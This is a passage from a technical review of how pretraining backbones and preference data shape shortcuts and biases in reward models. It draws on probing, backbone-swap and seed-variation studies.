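The claim that such measurements predict a fine-tuned model's behaviour comes from *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021). They began with an error made by BERT, an early pretrained model. After fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence implies another, BERT predicted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences share all their words. The error was puzzling because probes could recover a better cue, who did what to whom, from BERT with over 90% accuracy, and 10% of the training examples with this kind of overlap contradicted the shortcut.

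Lovering and colleagues proposed that two quantities determine which cue a model relies on. They call a cue the target if it always predicts the label, and spurious if it only tends to accompany the target in training. The first quantity is relative extractability, the ratio MDL(spurious)/MDL(target), which exceeds 1 when the target is easier to extract. The second is the evidence against the spurious cue, the share of training examples that contain it without the target. The higher the relative extractability, the smaller this share should need to be for the model to stop relying on the spurious cue.

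The first test used a small network without pretraining, which classified sequences of ten numbers. The spurious cue was always the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, which is just as easy to detect, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples contradicted the spurious cue. When the target was that the first and last numbers match, the network still made errors even with a large share of counterexamples. The codelength for this harder target was about 398,000 bits for 200,000 labels, almost twice the 200,000 bits needed when guessing. The classifiers had overfitted the small early blocks, and their confident mistakes on later examples added many bits. Codelengths like this one can still rank cues, but they aren't literal amounts of information.

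The main experiment fine-tuned pretrained models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. It used 20 pairs of cues, each made up of a target cue and a spurious one, such as sentence length, a particular word or verb tense. For each pair, the researchers found the smallest share of counterexamples at which the fine-tuned model became almost perfect. The rank correlation between that share and relative extractability was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. In most cases, relative extractability predicted behaviour better than the extractability of either cue alone. When the target cue was easier to extract than the spurious one, models relied on it even if the two had always agreed in training.

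This result carries over to reward models fairly well in one respect, because the classifiers learned in a similar way, with a pretrained backbone and a new head trained on labelled examples. But differences in the models and the data weaken the inference. GPT-2 showed the weakest correlation of the five models tested, and it was the only one trained to predict the next token from left to right, as the backbones of current reward models are. The target cue in these tasks also predicted the label perfectly. No cue does that in preference data, so length can keep some influence even at convergence, as in the two-cue calculation.

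The third difference, which matters most for tracing a shortcut to its source, is that Lovering and colleagues computed MDL by training the whole network to detect each cue, without freezing the backbone. Their codelength therefore measures how quickly fine-tuning learns a cue on its own, and they used it to predict what fine-tuning does with two cues at once. A strong correlation between the codelength and that behaviour is useful for forecasting, but it cannot separate what the backbone already represented from what gradient training can easily build. A frozen probe like Voita and Titov's comes closer to measuring salience, although the 2021 experiments don't show that it would predict behaviour equally well.

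Lovering and colleagues also say they have not shown that extractability causes a model to use a cue. They suggest training the model on an intermediate task that changes the cue's extractability, then checking whether the model's use of the cue changes too. *Probing as Quantifying the Inductive Bias of Pre-trained Representations*, which appeared later in 2021, likewise treats probing as a way to measure what a representation inclines a model to learn.

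### The same test under reinforcement learning

Cruz and colleagues applied the design to reinforcement learning. They started from a GPT-2 model already tuned on film reviews and gave it the opening of a review with a short prefix. They rewarded the model for continuing in a positive tone if the prefix contained the target cue, and in a negative tone otherwise. Before this training, they measured each cue's extractability with five probe runs per task.

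| Target cue | Spurious cue | MDL(spurious), bits | MDL(target), bits | Ratio | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces | Opening dash | 171 | 907 | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating out of ten | The word "review" | 117 | 207 | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | Opening "A" | 113 | 174 | 0.65 | 1% |
| Dollar sign, after any hash sign | Hash sign | 169 | 127 | 1.33 | none |
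| Dollar sign, before any hash sign | Hash sign | 169 | 107 | 1.58 | none |
| Opening dash | Even number of spaces | 897 | 159 | 5.64 | none |

The last column gives the share of training prompts that had to contain the spurious cue alone before the model earned high reward on new prompts of that kind. The order is as predicted. The first and last rows give the clearest comparison, since they use the same two cues with their roles exchanged. The model needed no counterexamples when the target was the dash, but needed them in half of the training prompts when the target was the space count.

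The evidence is weaker in the middle of the table, where the ratios 0.57 and 0.65 each have an uncertainty of 0.05. The fivefold difference in counterexamples between those two tasks therefore corresponds to a small and uncertain difference in extractability. A second set of four tasks, with toxicity as the tone to control, gave similar results. A larger GPT-2 did too, although the team had to reuse the smaller model's codelengths for it. They also discarded runs in which training failed on prompts with neither cue.

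The 50% figure needs a qualification, because a model that always writes negative text earns full reward on prompts with only the spurious cue, which call for a negative continuation. Cruz and colleagues think this may have happened in the space-counting task. With many counterexamples in training, reward fell sharply on prompts with both cues, where the right continuation was positive. The model had stopped following the dash but had probably not learned to count spaces.

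Results were also mixed on prompts with only the target cue, a combination that never occurred in training. More counterexamples raised the reward on these prompts in the rating task but mostly failed to do so where the target was hard to extract. Similarly, adding pairs in which a long wrong answer loses may teach a reward model to score long wrong answers lower without teaching it to score short correct ones highly, so a test set needs both kinds of answer.

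Lovering and colleagues trained their classifiers without reinforcement learning, but these classifiers are a closer analogy to reward models than the policy (the model that writes the text) that Cruz and colleagues trained. The policy's reward came from a fixed sentiment classifier combined with a rule that checked for the target cue, so Cruz and colleagues never trained a reward model on preference pairs.

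### Did pretraining make the cue easy?

A backbone may have a short code for length because pretraining taught it to track length, or because the architecture exposes length even when the weights are random. A different pretraining corpus could help only in the first case.

The control is to run the same probe, on the same labelled texts, on a copy of the architecture with random weights. Voita and Titov did this for ELMo. On parts of speech, the best trained layer gave 97.8% accuracy and the random copy gave 95.7%, a small gap that understates the effect of pretraining. The codelengths were much further apart, at 192,000 bits for the trained layer and 294,000 for the random copy. Their random copy kept ELMo's trained word embeddings, so the comparison shows only what pretraining contributed above that layer. Measuring the whole contribution requires randomising the embeddings too.

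*Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) compares pretrained BERT with a randomly initialised BERT, using a linear probe on a single summary vector for each text. The probe's results are measured as compression, and higher compression means the property is easier to extract.

| Property | Compression, random BERT | Compression, pretrained BERT |
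|---|---|---|
| Verb tense | 1.48 | 3.05 |
| Number of the subject | 1.39 | 2.11 |
| Second sentence uses only words from the first | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Sentence length | 3.0 | 2.19 |

A compression of 1 should mean that the probe learned nothing, but in these data the floor seems to be about 1.4. Random BERT scores 1.4 on the word-overlap property, although its probe is right only 60% of the time, which is too inaccurate to compress evenly split labels that much. The cause may be that bits were divided by natural-log units, which would inflate every value by a factor of 1.44. The comparison between the two columns would still hold.

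Of the nine linguistic properties Mendelson and Belinkov tested in this comparison, sentence length was the only one that was easier to extract from the random network than from the pretrained one. So in BERT, pretraining reduced the salience of length instead of creating it. BERT adds a position vector to every token, which probably makes length easy to extract even from an untrained copy. Many current backbones encode position inside the attention mechanism instead, and reward models score answers that can run to several hundred words, not single sentences, so anyone studying a reward model would need to repeat the measurement on its own backbone. Still, the result is another reason not to credit pretraining for how readable Moon and colleagues found length to be in Llama.

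Testing a random network can also provide evidence for the text-based version of simplicity bias, because a cue that is easy to extract from such a network is easy for reasons unrelated to what the backbone learned.

Pretraining can still affect the outcome by changing how easy the competing cue is to extract. Suppose length is easy to extract at every stage of pretraining, but correctness becomes extractable only late. A reward model built on an early checkpoint should then rely on length more than one built on a late checkpoint, even though the codelength for length is the same at both. A comparison of the pretrained backbone with its random copy therefore needs the ratio of the two cues' codelengths as well as each codelength separately.

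Running the probe on a series of checkpoints shows how this comparison changes during pretraining. Warstadt and colleagues (2020), whom Lovering and colleagues cite as concurrent work, asked how much pretraining data RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, needs before it shifts from surface cues to linguistic ones. The series should end with both the purely pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version, because most reward models start from an instruction-tuned model. A cue that becomes extractable only after instruction tuning does not come from pretraining. Running this series requires a model whose developers have released intermediate checkpoints.

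*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a related method, conditional probing, which measures what a representation contributes beyond a baseline. If the baseline is the word embeddings, a conditional probe for length would measure only the information that the rest of the backbone adds to them.

### Why a probe on the finished model is no substitute

Probing the finished reward model is not a safe substitute for probing the backbone, because a model that relies on length may not represent it more clearly than one that ignores it. The main experiments of Mendelson and Belinkov are evidence for this. They fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, both in the ordinary way and with methods designed to stop it from using word overlap. These methods first let a weaker model capture the shortcut, then reduce how much the main model learns from examples the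 weaker one already gets right.

On one large dataset, compression for word overlap was 1.9 in pretrained BERT, 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning, and between 3.6 and 4.9 after fine-tuning with the debiasing methods. The debiasing methods also raised accuracy on test sentences where word overlap gives the wrong answer, from 39% to as much as 75%. The models whose predictions relied least on the shortcut tended to represent it most clearly. Making one of the methods more aggressive increased this effect.

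The pattern has exceptions. Robustness and extractability were positively correlated in six of seven combinations of dataset and shortcut and negatively correlated in the other, and each correlation is based on only six to eight models. On another dataset, two debiased models became more robust while the shortcut became slightly harder to extract. Even so, extractability after fine-tuning clearly does not measure reliance. A plausible reason is that a model has to detect a cue to correct for it, just as the head in the two-cue calculation needs a length direction to cancel an unwanted length effect.

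The timing of the probe matters for finding the source, because most of the rise above the random baseline in these results came from fine-tuning. Probing the finished model would therefore have overstated how salient the cue was in the backbone at the start.

Even a correctly timed probe can find a cue that is easy to extract and that the model uses, but that doesn't cause the bias in question. *MultiContrievers* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) studied retrievers, models that score how relevant a document is to a query. Like reward models, retrievers start from a pretrained backbone and learn scores by comparison. The retrievers performed unequally on queries about men and queries about women, and gender was easy to extract from their representations. Removing the gender information lowered accuracy on queries that required it, so the retrievers had been using it, but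 the gap in performance between the two kinds of query stayed the same. The researchers conclude that the gap came from the documents or the queries themselves. They also cite earlier work by Orgad and colleagues (2022) on classification tasks, where removing gender information did reduce the bias. Whether an easily extracted cue causes a bias can therefore depend on the setting.

A probe also cannot detect disposition, meaning whether the backbone leans towards long answers or away from them. If the labels on the 1,000 answers in the worked example are swapped, so that "long" becomes "short" and the reverse, a probe trained on them needs exactly as many bits as before, because the two groups are just as hard to separate. Fein and colleagues found some finished reward models that favor long answers and others that favor short ones, and two backbones with identical codelengths for length could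 in principle produce one of each. Measuring the direction requires the backbone's own output probabilities.

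## Swapping the backbone while keeping the preference data fixed

Two groups of researchers have fine-tuned different backbones on the same preference pairs, and they reached opposite conclusions for different cues. One found that the reward models' responses to words that express values still depended on the backbone, while the other found that reward models built on different backbones came to agree on statements about the writer's gender or race. Neither group measured length, so their results apply to a length shortcut only by analogy.

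### How reward models on Llama and Gemma score value words

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, took ten high-scoring reward models from RewardBench, a public leaderboard. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2) as a reply to the question about the greatest thing ever. One developer had trained two of the ten on the same preference data, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "love" and its lowest to slurs and words for violence. The Llama-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "freedom" and its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code.

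Across all ten models, backbone family accounted for over a quarter of the variation in how similarly two models ranked the tokens. But it added little once the regression also included leaderboard rank, which had a coefficient of 0.69, compared with 0.05 for the backbone. That adjustment is probably too severe, because the backbone helps determine a model's rank, so adjusting for rank removes part of the backbone's effect. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, and they ranked above every Llama-based model in the set.

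In the same study, all ten reward models gave higher scores to more common English words when the prompt asked for the best thing ever, and seven did when it asked for the worst. Positive words are more common in English, which could explain some of the effect. But after adjustment for how positive each word is, the effect appeared in two models for "best" and eight for "worst". Christian and colleagues suspect that it comes from pretraining, since a language model learns to give frequent words a high probability.

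In their 2026 paper, Christian and colleagues tested the difference between Llama and Gemma more thoroughly. They again used ten RewardBench models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. Scoring every token on many prompts would have taken too much computing, so they scored words from two dictionaries that psychologists had compiled and validated. One sorts words into agency (a person's own goals) and communion (ties to other people). The other covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. The 54 prompts were rewordings of a single question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

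Llama leaned towards agency and Gemma towards communion in response to prompts for the best thing, and these leanings reversed for prompts for the worst. The reversal is an important control because a model that ranked agency words high regardless of the question would not have shown it. The researchers call the effect medium, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two group averages in units of their spread) of 0.40 to 0.43.

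The results for moral words were less consistent. When prompts asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness words higher, while Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher. When prompts asked for the worst thing, only the difference for care clearly reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect the words themselves more than a judgement of what the words stand for.

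These preferences are relative, since even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. They averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

### From the scores back to the backbone's probabilities

The public reward models differ in training data and method as well as in backbone, so Christian and colleagues looked for the same split in the backbones. Using 82 nouns in both vocabularies, they found it in both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The split again reversed for "worst" prompts. For this pair of models, the split therefore began before instruction tuning.

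To compare whole vocabularies, they used a result from the theory of RLHF. Suppose that training adjusts a language model $\pi_{\text{base}}$ to earn a high reward $r$, with a penalty for moving far from where it started. The best possible result is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(\beta\, r(x,y)\big)$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training follows the reward and $Z_x$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

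$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The formula works even if nobody trained the second model from the first. With Gemma as $\pi_{\text{base}}$ and Llama as $\pi_r$, it gives the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama, and one can rank tokens by that reward just as one ranks them by a reward model's score.

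In practice the raw log-ratio is dominated by tokens that neither model would ever write. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a garbled token has a probability of $10^{-12}$ under Gemma and $10^{-8}$ under Llama. Its log-ratio is 9.2. A real word with probability 0.2 under Gemma and 0.6 under Llama gets only 1.1. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which gives the mixture-weighted log-ratio:

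$$\text{MWLR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Here $p$ is the token's probability under the first model and $q$ is its probability under the second. The real word now scores 0.44 and the garbled token scores about 0.00000005.

They checked the measure by fine-tuning Gemma to answer such questions with one of ten authority words, including "obedience" and "duty", and comparing the fine-tuned model with the original. The measure put all ten words at the top of the ranking.

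In a comparison of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B with Gemma 2 2B, "Freedom" scored highest of 85,517 shared tokens, at 0.50. "Love" scored second lowest, at −0.39, above only a marker for bold text. Across 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, with up to 70 billion parameters for Llama and 27 billion for Gemma, "Freedom" always scored above "Love", and the gap tended to grow with model size.

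The bold-text marker shows a limitation of the method. The score reflects any difference in how the two models are likely to begin an answer, including formatting habits. The 21 comparisons also used instruction-tuned models, so the evidence for an origin in pretraining rests on the 82 nouns.

### Training both backbones on identical pairs

A match between a backbone's probabilities and a reward model's scores doesn't prove that one produced the other, so Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They trained each model for two passes over the data, saved a copy every 1,000 steps, and had each copy score the full vocabulary.

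In the run on 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap narrowed and then levelled off before training had gone through all the pairs once, which took about 4,800 steps of 16 pairs each. Between the first and last saved copies, the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy" and "decision".

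Further runs used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second dataset, Unified Feedback. In these runs, the gap between Llama and Gemma faded at about 100,000 pairs. The source of the data made little difference to the gap. Because every run made two passes over its data, the largest run also took about eight times as many steps as the smallest. But more steps alone probably wouldn't remove the gap, since in the Skywork run it stopped shrinking while training continued.

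Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was the Qwen backbone whose gap persisted. The reward model built on it favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one did, and its gap did not narrow during training on the Skywork pairs and may have widened.

A gap also remains between two public reward models, one on Llama and one on Gemma, that another team trained on more than 630,000 pairs. That team used a regulariser that preserves the backbone's ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues point out that it may also preserve the backbone's biases, so we cannot infer from these models what the same amount of data would do under ordinary training.

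### Full-length answers and finished assistants

Reward models normally score whole answers, not single words. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the backbone also affects how reward models rank whole answers. They had eight language models answer 977 prompts, then had reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu rank the eight answers to each prompt. (Tulu is a family of assistants that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama's pretrained model.) Some of the language models write better answers than others, but every reward model ranked the same answers, so the researchers could check whether, for instance, the reward models built on Qwen ranked Qwen's answers higher than the others did.

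Reward models on all three backbones favoured answers from their own family. The bias was slight but statistically significant, and it held separately among reward models trained on Tulu's preference data and among those trained on Skywork's. The preference data also had an effect, since reward models trained on the Tulu pairs, some of which contain answers written by a Tulu model, favoured Tulu's answers more than those trained on the Skywork pairs did.

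One possible explanation is that the new reward head partly recovers the probability the backbone assigns to the text, since a language model usually gives high probability to answers like its own. Malik and colleagues did not test this. If this is right, it matters for diagnosing length bias, because a reward model whose backbone tends to write long answers could score long answers higher for resembling the backbone's output, even if length itself did not raise the score.

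Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, ran a related experiment on language models that had been through preference training. They combined two backbones (Qwen2.5-Instruct and Llama-3.1-Instruct), two feedback datasets and two training algorithms into eight set-ups. They asked each model what a person would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake, and used its choices to estimate how much weight it gave to being informative, being kind, and appearing to be one or the other.

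The weights moved most in the first quarter of training. The backbone appeared to affect their final values more than the dataset or the algorithm did. The timing resembles that in the reward models built on Llama and Gemma, but the evidence is indirect because these models keep the output layer, which reward models do not. Half of the set-ups also used reinforcement learning with one fixed reward model, ArmoRM, which is built on Llama. In those set-ups, the labels in the feedback dataset did not determine the reward, which may have made the dataset look less important than it is.

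### Where the preference data set the direction

Kumar and colleagues, who put "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of identical answers, also compared backbones and found that the reward models built on them agreed. Most of their data came from four Reddit forums, with roughly 10,000 pairs each. In each pair, the preferred answer was the comment with more upvotes.

They first tested the backbones without any preference training. They showed each one two copies of an answer with different prefixes, asked which was better, and compared the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token. Each backbone had its own pattern of preferences. Flan-T5 Large, for example, strongly preferred "I am white." to "I am hispanic.", while Falcon 7B had the opposite preference.

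After training on the Reddit pairs, these differences in direction largely disappeared. The reward models consistently preferred "woman" to "man", and either prefix to none. For race the usual order was black, Hispanic, white and no prefix, though less consistently. (The analysis of direction leaves out OPT 350M, which was too inaccurate.) The strength of the effect still varied between backbones, as the results for the legal-advice forum show:

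| Backbone | Win-rate deviation, gender | Win-rate deviation, race | Accuracy deviation, gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 350M | 0.439 | 0.322 | 0.042 |
| Flan-T5 Large | 0.479 | 0.484 | 0.110 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.417 | 0.380 | 0.139 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.364 | 0.333 | 0.062 |
| Llama 7B | 0.454 | 0.409 | 0.096 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.441 | 0.366 | 0.053 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.374 | 0.335 | 0.058 |

The win-rate deviation is the distance between a prefix's win rate and 50%, averaged over all pairs of prefixes, including comparisons with no prefix. A deviation of 0.364 means the favoured prefix wins about 86% of the time, and 0.479 means about 98%. The accuracy deviation is the average change, when prefixes are added to both answers, in how often the reward model picks the answer people preferred. Without prefixes, the reward models on GPT-J and Llama 2 7B were almost equally accurate, at about 79%, but gender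 prefixes shifted the GPT-J model's accuracy by 14 percentage points on average and the Llama 2 model's by only 5.

Kumar and colleagues then trained reward models on a dataset from Anthropic with machine-written answers. These models preferred no prefix to either gender prefix, the reverse of the Reddit result. The order for race also roughly reversed, with "black" last, though these results were noisier. The researchers suggest that a statement like "I am a man." looks out of place in a machine-written answer. Changing the data while keeping the backbones fixed reversed several preferences, which is good evidence that the data determined their direction.

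However, the preference for "woman" over "man" did not reverse on the Anthropic data, where "woman" still ranked level with "man" or above it. The change of dataset therefore provides much weaker evidence that the labels are responsible for this preference.

The team also tried to remove the effect by augmenting the data. For each Reddit pair, they added three copies with randomly chosen prefixes in front of the two answers and kept the original label, so the prefix carried no information about which answer won. A reward model trained this way on Llama 2 7B had almost no preference among the identity prefixes and lost little accuracy. Augmenting with race prefixes also reduced the effect of gender prefixes on accuracy, though less than augmenting with gender prefixes did.

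This shows that preference data can remove the bias, but not that the original data created it, because balanced examples would also suppress a preference inherited from the backbone. The augmented model also clearly preferred answers with no prefix. Kumar and colleagues interpret this as the model becoming better at recognising irrelevant text, but it might instead be an inherited preference that balanced data would be expected to leave in place.

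### Why the two results differ

The amount of data can't explain why the two studies disagree. Kumar and colleagues found agreement after one pass over roughly 10,000 pairs, while Christian and colleagues still found a gap after two passes over 77,000.

Part of the disagreement comes from what the two groups measured. Kumar and colleagues measured which prefix wins, while Christian and colleagues measured how far apart two families are in their rankings. Llama and Gemma mostly agree on which kind of value word wins, since both families put more communion than agency words in their top ten, but the table shows that the backbones differ when compared by how far apart they are on prefixes. The published numbers directly support this explanation, but how much it explains is less certain, because some of the differences in the table could be noise between training runs, and win rates are capped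 at 100%, which compresses differences near the top. A win rate also ignores the size of the score gap, so two reward models could both prefer "woman" every time by very different margins.

The preference pairs may also contain more information about one cue than about the other. Suppose that early in training two reward models differ by $D$ in how much influence they give a cue, and that the labels pull both towards the same value. Only pairs whose answers differ in the cue exert this pull. If a share $f$ of the pairs are of this kind, and if one step would close a fraction $k$ of the gap when all of them were, then the gap after $n$ steps is roughly

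$$D_n = D\,(1 - kf)^n$$

With invented values of $k = 0.01$ and $n = 5{,}000$, the gap shrinks to under 1% of its original size if a tenth of the pairs test the cue. If only one pair in a thousand does, 95% of the gap remains. A preference for agency or communion probably consists of many smaller leanings, some of which the pairs test often and others almost never. The total gap would therefore narrow quickly at first and then appear to stop, as it did for Llama and Gemma.

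That account is conjecture, because neither group reports how many of its pairs are relevant to its cue. Presumably few Reddit comments begin with exactly "I am a woman.", so the reward models must have generalised from something related, perhaps from comments in which people mention their own circumstances. Counting such comments and checking how often they are preferred would be an easy test.

Malik and colleagues' results indirectly support the idea that the relative influence of the backbone and the preference data depends on the cue. They trained reward models from several backbones on two preference datasets and tested them on different skills. The scores below are the percentage of prompts on which the best reward model for each combination of backbone and dataset picked the one good answer out of four. "Focus" means telling an on-topic answer from off-topic ones.

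| Backbone | Maths, Tulu data | Maths, Skywork data | Focus, Tulu data | Focus, Skywork data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 62.3 | 60.7 | 71.3 | 93.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.9 | 66.7 | 76.2 | 92.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 64.5 | 71.6 | 76.0 | 83.4 |

Changing the data made more difference to focus scores than changing the backbone, by up to 22 points. On maths, the backbones scored nearly the same when trained on the Tulu data but 11 points apart when trained on the Skywork data. The maths test has only 183 problems, so differences of two or three points mean little. These scores measure ability, not bias, but ability also matters for shortcuts, because a backbone that clearly represents mathematical correctness gives the reward head a signal to use instead of length.

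Another possible reason is how Kumar and colleagues measured the backbones' initial preferences. Asking a backbone to pick the better of two answers tests its ability to judge as well as its leanings, and the prompted backbones were much less accurate judges than the trained reward models. Their distinctive patterns could partly reflect how each one handles an unfamiliar question. If so, the backbones may have had more in common before training than the test suggests, and the later agreement would be less surprising. A measurement closer to the one for value words would compare the probabilities that a backbone gives to "I am a woman." and "I am a man." as the opening of an answer. Raw probabilities would be usable here because the two sentences are almost the same length.

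The inputs were also very different. A one-word answer is unlike almost anything in preference data, so the reward model has to extrapolate, and the backbone may have more influence when it does. A prefixed Reddit comment is mostly ordinary training text. Christian and colleagues found similar patterns in 2025 with short sequences of several tokens, but they had used an optimiser to search for high-scoring sequences, which are not typical answers either. This explanation remains a guess until someone adds agency or communion statements to otherwise identical full-length answers and checks whether the gap between backbones persists.

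The same is true of differences in training method. Christian and colleagues used LoRA, which restricts how far the backbone can change. Kumar and colleagues don't report whether they updated every weight. Their reward model also took both answers in one input, which may make it more sensitive to small differences between them, such as a prefix. Nobody has trained the same backbones on the same pairs both ways and compared the results.

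### What a swap leaves mixed together

Replacing Llama with Gemma changes the architecture, tokenizer, model size and instruction tuning as well as the pretraining data. Christian and colleagues reduce some of these concerns. They compared only words that both tokenizers contain, and they found the same split across many model sizes and in the purely pretrained versions. But their own reward models all started from instruction-tuned backbones, so they did not show that the pretrained versions would have produced the same gap.

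Instruction tuning alone can make a considerable difference to a reward model's score. The Tulu 3 and Llama Instruct backbones that Malik and colleagues used both started from Llama 3.1 8B, so they share an architecture, a tokenizer and pretraining. With the same combined preference data, the best reward model on Llama Instruct averaged 72.8 on the benchmark. Those on three successive stages of Tulu's training averaged 68.2 to 68.7, and one on the purely pretrained model averaged 64.9. If two reward models have different biases, then, pretraining is not necessarily the reason. On maths, however, Qwen's advantage over Llama was already present before instruction tuning, as reward models on the purely pretrained versions scored 68.3 for Qwen and 61.2 for Llama.

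Identical training settings can also affect two backbones differently. Christian and colleagues used the same settings for both, but a learning rate that suits one backbone may be too low for the other, so one reward model moves further from its starting point. Kumar and colleagues avoided this problem by tuning the learning rate separately for each backbone, but their training was therefore not identical. A persistent gap between the reward models is more convincing if it appears under both approaches.

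Even a perfectly controlled swap does not separate salience from disposition, since a new backbone changes both. The value-word results point to disposition, because the backbones' own probabilities lean the same way as the reward models do. Differences in the strength of the prefix effect could come from either. Some variation between backbones may also come from chance in pretraining, which only repeated pretraining with different random seeds can measure.

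Agreement between backbones is also ambiguous. They may share a bias from similar web text, in which case swapping them would make no difference and the bias would seem to come from the preference data. When changing the preference data reverses a preference, as it did for answers without a prefix, shared pretraining cannot be the whole explanation. The preference for "woman" over "man" appeared with both datasets, so shared pretraining remains a possible source. If reward models on every backbone preferred long answers, the source would be just as unclear until someone also changed the preference data.

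## Varying the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed separately

Changing a random seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator, changes far fewer things than replacing Llama with Gemma. In pretraining, the seed sets the model's initial weights and the order in which it sees its training text, while the architecture, tokenizer and corpus stay the same. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in language models, explains that the fine-tuning seed affects the order of the training batches and the initial values of parameters. For a reward model, those parameters include the new head.

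If two reward models share a backbone and a set of preference pairs but still score answers differently, the difference comes from chance in fine-tuning. If reward models differ more when their backbones come from separate pretraining runs, the extra difference comes from pretraining. Comparing seeds therefore gives cleaner evidence of inheritance than comparing model families, but only for features that vary by chance between pretraining runs.

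### Twenty-five reward models for each task and size

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), using a different seed for each of the five. T5 is a Google model that learns by restoring missing pieces of web text. No pretraining run covered the whole corpus, so the five models at each size saw different samples of it. The team then fine-tuned each model with five different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. None of the pretrained models had been instruction-tuned, so instruction tuning can't explain differences between them.

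Two tasks used human preference pairs, one for summaries of Reddit posts and one for a helpful assistant's replies. For a third task, the team trained models to judge whether one text follows from another, then used them to reward factually consistent news summaries. In the two preference tasks, a small penalty kept the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero. This removed the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, so the team could average scores across models.

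The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs, but they often disagreed about which of 16 newly sampled answers was best:

| Task | Model size | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Same pick, shared pretraining seed | Same pick, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220M | 65.8 ± 0.3% | 69.5% | 44.7% |
| Summaries | 770M | 69.3 ± 0.7% | 65.1% | 39.4% |
| Summaries | 3B | 71.4 ± 0.8% | 56.7% | 40.0% |
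| Assistant replies | 220M | 66.7 ± 0.7% | 62.0% | 40.6% |
| Assistant replies | 770M | 68.5 ± 0.4% | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| Assistant replies | 3B | 69.2 ± 0.6% | 54.7% | 43.6% |

Two models with different pretraining seeds picked different answers more than half the time on both tasks and at every size. Some of these disagreements are probably harmless, because several of the 16 answers may be about equally good. Models with a shared pretraining seed agreed more often, but at 3 billion parameters they still picked different answers 43% to 45% of the time. Their agreement fell as the models grew, while agreement between models with different pretraining seeds changed little. Chance in fine-tuning therefore seems to matter more in the larger models.

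Training a summariser against one reward model with reinforcement learning increased the disagreement between the reward models. The rank correlation between their scores fell during training, and it fell most when the penalty for moving away from the starting policy was weak. The correlation was lower for pairs with different pretraining seeds than for pairs that shared one.

### How much of the score depends on each seed

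Relative to the average for its prompt, the score of an answer $y$ has three parts:

$$r_{ij}(y) = m(y) + P_i(y) + F_{ij}(y)$$

Here $m$ is common to all 25 models, $P_i$ is the deviation common to the five models built on backbone $i$, and $F_{ij}$ is the deviation of a single fine-tuning run. The answer a model scores highest tends to have high values of all three. Another model on the same backbone shares $m$ and $P_i$, while a model on a different backbone shares only $m$. The scores other models give that answer therefore show how large each part is.

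When the 3-billion-parameter models chose among 64 summaries, an average summary scored 0.67. The chosen summary scored 2.88 according to the model that picked it, 2.63 according to models with the same pretraining seed, and 2.35 according to the others. Of the total rise of 2.21, about 1.68 was common to all the models, 0.28 depended on the pretraining seed, and 0.25 depended on the fine-tuning run. If the three parts are independent and roughly normally distributed, they make up the same proportions of the variance in scores between answers to one prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues do not calculate these shares, but their published averages imply the following values:

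| Task | Model size | Common to all seeds | Pretraining seed | Fine-tuning run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220M | 80% | 15% | 6% |
| Summaries | 770M | 74% | 19% | 8% |
| Summaries | 3B | 76% | 13% | 11% |
| Assistant replies | 220M | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Assistant replies | 770M | 79% | 11% | 10% |
| Assistant replies | 3B | 81% | 8% | 11% |

The strongest forms of the simplicity bias and label correlation explanations predict that the pretraining seed makes no difference, so these results count against them. But about three-quarters or more of the variance is common to all seeds, and that includes real differences in quality as well as any shortcut that every model shares.

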